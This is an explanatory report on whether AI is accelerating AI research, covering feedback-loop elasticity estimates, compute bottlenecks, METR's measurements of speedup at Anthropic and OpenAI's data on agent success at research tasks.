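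Those answers allow a rough estimate of how much the agents raise research output. Suppose output equals compute to the power *a* times staff to the power 1 − *a*. If losing 30% of the compute cuts output as much as losing 40% of the staff, *a* is about 0.59 and either loss cuts output by 19%. Agents that exactly make up for that loss therefore raise output about 1.23-fold. The formula is simple and the question was hypothetical, but 1.23x is far below the speedups engineers report for themselves.

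People also have to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. If AI cannot do some of this work, the people who do it limit the whole process, however much compute a company adds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit:

maximum research capacity = *L* ÷ (1 − *α*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

*L* is the amount of human labour, *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If *σ* is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, so with 30% of tasks automated, the limit is 1.43 times human capacity, the same as for instant coding.

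| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if *σ* = 0 | Limit if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4x | 2x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x |
| 99% | 100x | 10,000x |

The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal. Automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% raises the limit at least tenfold, while a company that automates coding but little else stays near the top of the table.

AI agents can be productive at research and still run out of ideas, as they did in a METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents quickly find the easiest improvements. Better models may find harder ones, so the result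 describes the agents of mid-2026 and not a permanent limit.

Past productivity gains are also a reason for caution. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took him a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code libraries. Yet the pace of progress stayed roughly constant over that decade, apparently because the remaining problems got harder as the tools improved.

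### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Whether the loop between better algorithms and more capable AI can keep accelerating without more staff or compute depends on how much of the gain survives each time round. Cunningham and colleagues express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Their condition is

return to research × *e* × response of capability > 1

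- The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Research effort combines people, AI and compute for experiments.
- *e* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- The response of capability is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

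They estimate the return to research by dividing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. For capability they use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which makes *e* approximately the fraction by which one more ECI point raises research effort. On this scale the response of capability is 6.5. The condition becomes

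1 × 6.5 × *e* > 1

and holds if *e* is above about 0.15. One ECI point would have to add about 15% to research effort.

An example shows why this is the tipping point. If researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by 10%, the ECI goes up by about 0.6 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort then rises by about 10%. With a return of 1, that is just enough to find the next 10% improvement as quickly as the last, even though it is harder to find. With a smaller boost, each improvement takes longer than the one before.

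Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues could not find a direct measurement of this, so they made a rough estimate from reported uplift. They took AI's effect on engineering to be about zero when Claude Code came out in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of that time, and Anthropic's staff have reported a 4x uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

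4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point, which is well short of 15%. The staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the two halves of the calculation do not quite match.

### How much the calculation depends on its assumptions

The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. It is about 0.56 with a 4x uplift over 16 points, and acceleration becomes self-sustaining above 1. The table shows the strength under different assumptions, mostly changed one at a time.

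| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 0.56 |
| True uplift is 2x | 15% | 0.28 |
| Human work makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 0.19 |
| Research effort grows 5x a year | 23% | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year | 7% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year, and the response of capability is 3.9 | 12% | 0.71 |

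The loop exceeds 1 in only one row, which uses Epoch AI's best estimate of efficiency growth. But combining that estimate with a response of 6.5 predicts about 25 ECI points a year, far more than the 14 to 16 observed. Lowering the response to fit the observed rate, as in the last row, brings the loop back below 1.

The third row may be the most important, because uplift measures how much faster people work, and people account for only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, even a true 4x uplift adds much less than 9% per point.

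Cunningham and colleagues still think the feedback loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham's group concludes that acceleration was probably not self-sustaining in September but could soon become so.

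More recently, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. To meet the 15% condition, productivity would have to double within about 4.5 ECI points, or about two months at the recent pace of 29 points a year. The reported doubling probably took longer, so even this increase does not clearly meet the condition.

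The figure comes from informal polls and interviews. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### Faster progress without a runaway loop

A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. If compute and staff keep growing at their usual rates, the equations imply that AI progress eventually settles at

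1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

times the pace it would have without AI's help. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and 0.56 makes it 2.3 times as fast. METR's November estimates imply that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its historical level, which a loop with a strength of 0.41 would produce in the long run.

A single measurement of speed therefore cannot show how strong the loop is. A speedup of this size could occur in a loop too weak to ever become self-sustaining, or in a much stronger one whose effects have only begun to appear, since the pace takes time to settle.

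Even if the loop's strength starts above 1, it might later fall below 1. Suppose a training run has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step almost free roughly halves the total cost, but the total can't fall much further because the other step costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, leading to bursts of progress they call "growth spurts".

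In another feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better AI. This loop is slower because factories and power stations take time to build, but the combined strength of the two loops could be above 1 even if neither is above 1 alone.

### Whether AI researchers can make up for limited compute

The most disputed question is what would happen if a company had almost unlimited AI researchers but no extra chips. Eth and Davidson considered a company that had fully automated its AI research in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define *r* as the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research to date doubles. This measure is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research.

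If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Specifically, each takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and *r* is 2, four doublings take about two and a half months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 15 months and the next one takes 16 more.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields. The median for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adding improvements that efficiency measures leave out, they put *r* at roughly 1 to 4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research.

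All these estimates come from years when compute was also growing. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra experiments this compute allowed, so Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with fixed hardware. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at 30% to 60%, assuming society does not intervene.

They also give several ways in which AI researchers might get around a shortage of chips:

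- more efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them;
- small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI showed when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with under a thousandth of its compute;
- tireless AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear;
- research could move towards methods that need little compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models.

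The counterargument is that useful experiments may need more compute as the best models grow. If a company's leading model used a million times as much compute as GPT-3, researchers might learn little about how to improve it from an experiment the size of GPT-3.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour and compute can replace each other, using data on how AI companies divided their spending between the two as relative prices changed. Their two models produced opposite results. In the main model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so many more AI researchers could keep progress going on the same chips. The other model accounted for experiments at the scale of the largest training runs, and its estimated elasticity of substitution was about zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve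 almost nothing without more compute.

The models give different results because they use different counts of experiments. If a company's compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but the number it can run that are as large as its largest run stays the same. Researchers do not know which number matters more for progress.

This is hard to determine from past data because leading companies increased staff and compute together. None has increased its number of researchers a hundredfold while keeping the same chips. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate wages and research compute from limited information.

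Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains depended on scale, which makes the compute problem look worse. But training runs were growing every year, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working with fixed compute might look for and find such methods.

METR did not see significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. This is evidence against the idea that a bottleneck is already limiting progress there. It is weaker evidence that a company with fixed hardware could keep progressing, because Anthropic's compute was still growing during the period METR studied.

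### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's staff provided an early test when they began using Mythos Preview heavily in their research. Wiblin points out that progress still seemed to return to its earlier rate over the next two months. A strong feedback loop should have kept the pace high, though two months may be too short for better research to show up in a finished model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration, though Zvi reports that it put the speedup at 1.5x or more. METR's later estimate of 1.9x is higher partly because it adds newer models to the same trend, so the two estimates are not independent.

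Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that progress has been much faster since the summer of 2026. METR's estimate supports his claim for Anthropic, but reasonable changes to the analysis moved the estimate anywhere from 1.1x to 2.9x (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. This makes AI a likely cause, but the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is still a judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic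 redacted had several plausible interpretations.

If METR is right, faster coding alone probably can't explain the result. Suppose that without AI's help, training compute would grow 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. For overall progress to be 1.7 times faster with no change in compute growth, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.7 times faster. Even instant coding could not achieve that unless coding had taken up more than 60% of research time. If it took up less, AI must also be helping with experiments, data and decisions.

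OpenAI's records of real research tasks give a less dramatic picture. Naam read the company's data for January to July as showing little improvement. OpenAI has since published results up to October:

| Time a person would need | Agents' success in March | Agents' success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Much of the increase may have come after July, so Naam could have been right about the months he studied. If the odds of success equal the time horizon divided by the length of the task, the October figures imply a horizon of about three hours. That is much shorter than METR's 17 hours in April, which supports his view that standard tests overstate what AI can do in real work. But the implied horizon has doubled every four to five months, about as fast as METR's.

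Agents' success also varied with the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

Open-ended research remains difficult too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and newer models might do better, but we would expect this outcome if AI had automated much of the coding and less of the scientific judgement.

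Companies now describe the loop as already happening. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. In November, OpenAI gave a model its first "High" rating for self-improvement, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The rating covers what the model can do and doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research goes. Neither company has published an estimate comparable to METR's.

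Anthropic's formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study, thinks the company already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had concluded otherwise in its August report.

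### What would show the loop at work

The clearest sign of a strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, would be progress that kept accelerating while growth in compute and staff did not. If the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, that would be weaker evidence, because a moderate loop or some other lasting change in how a company trains its models could also cause it. If compute growth slowed, as it may before 2030, and AI kept improving as fast as before, that would be strong evidence that AI researchers can make up for slower growth in compute.

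A company could also measure *e* directly by giving some research teams its newest model and others a model ten ECI points weaker, with the same compute for every team. A one-point difference would be too small to detect. The teams with the newer model should get about four times as much research done at 15% a point, or about 2.4 times as much at 9%. Judges would have to score the value of the findings rather than count experiments or lines of code, because a team can produce more of both without learning more.

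Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier way to study the compute question, which is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The last figure would be especially useful because AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still came up with nearly all of the ideas.
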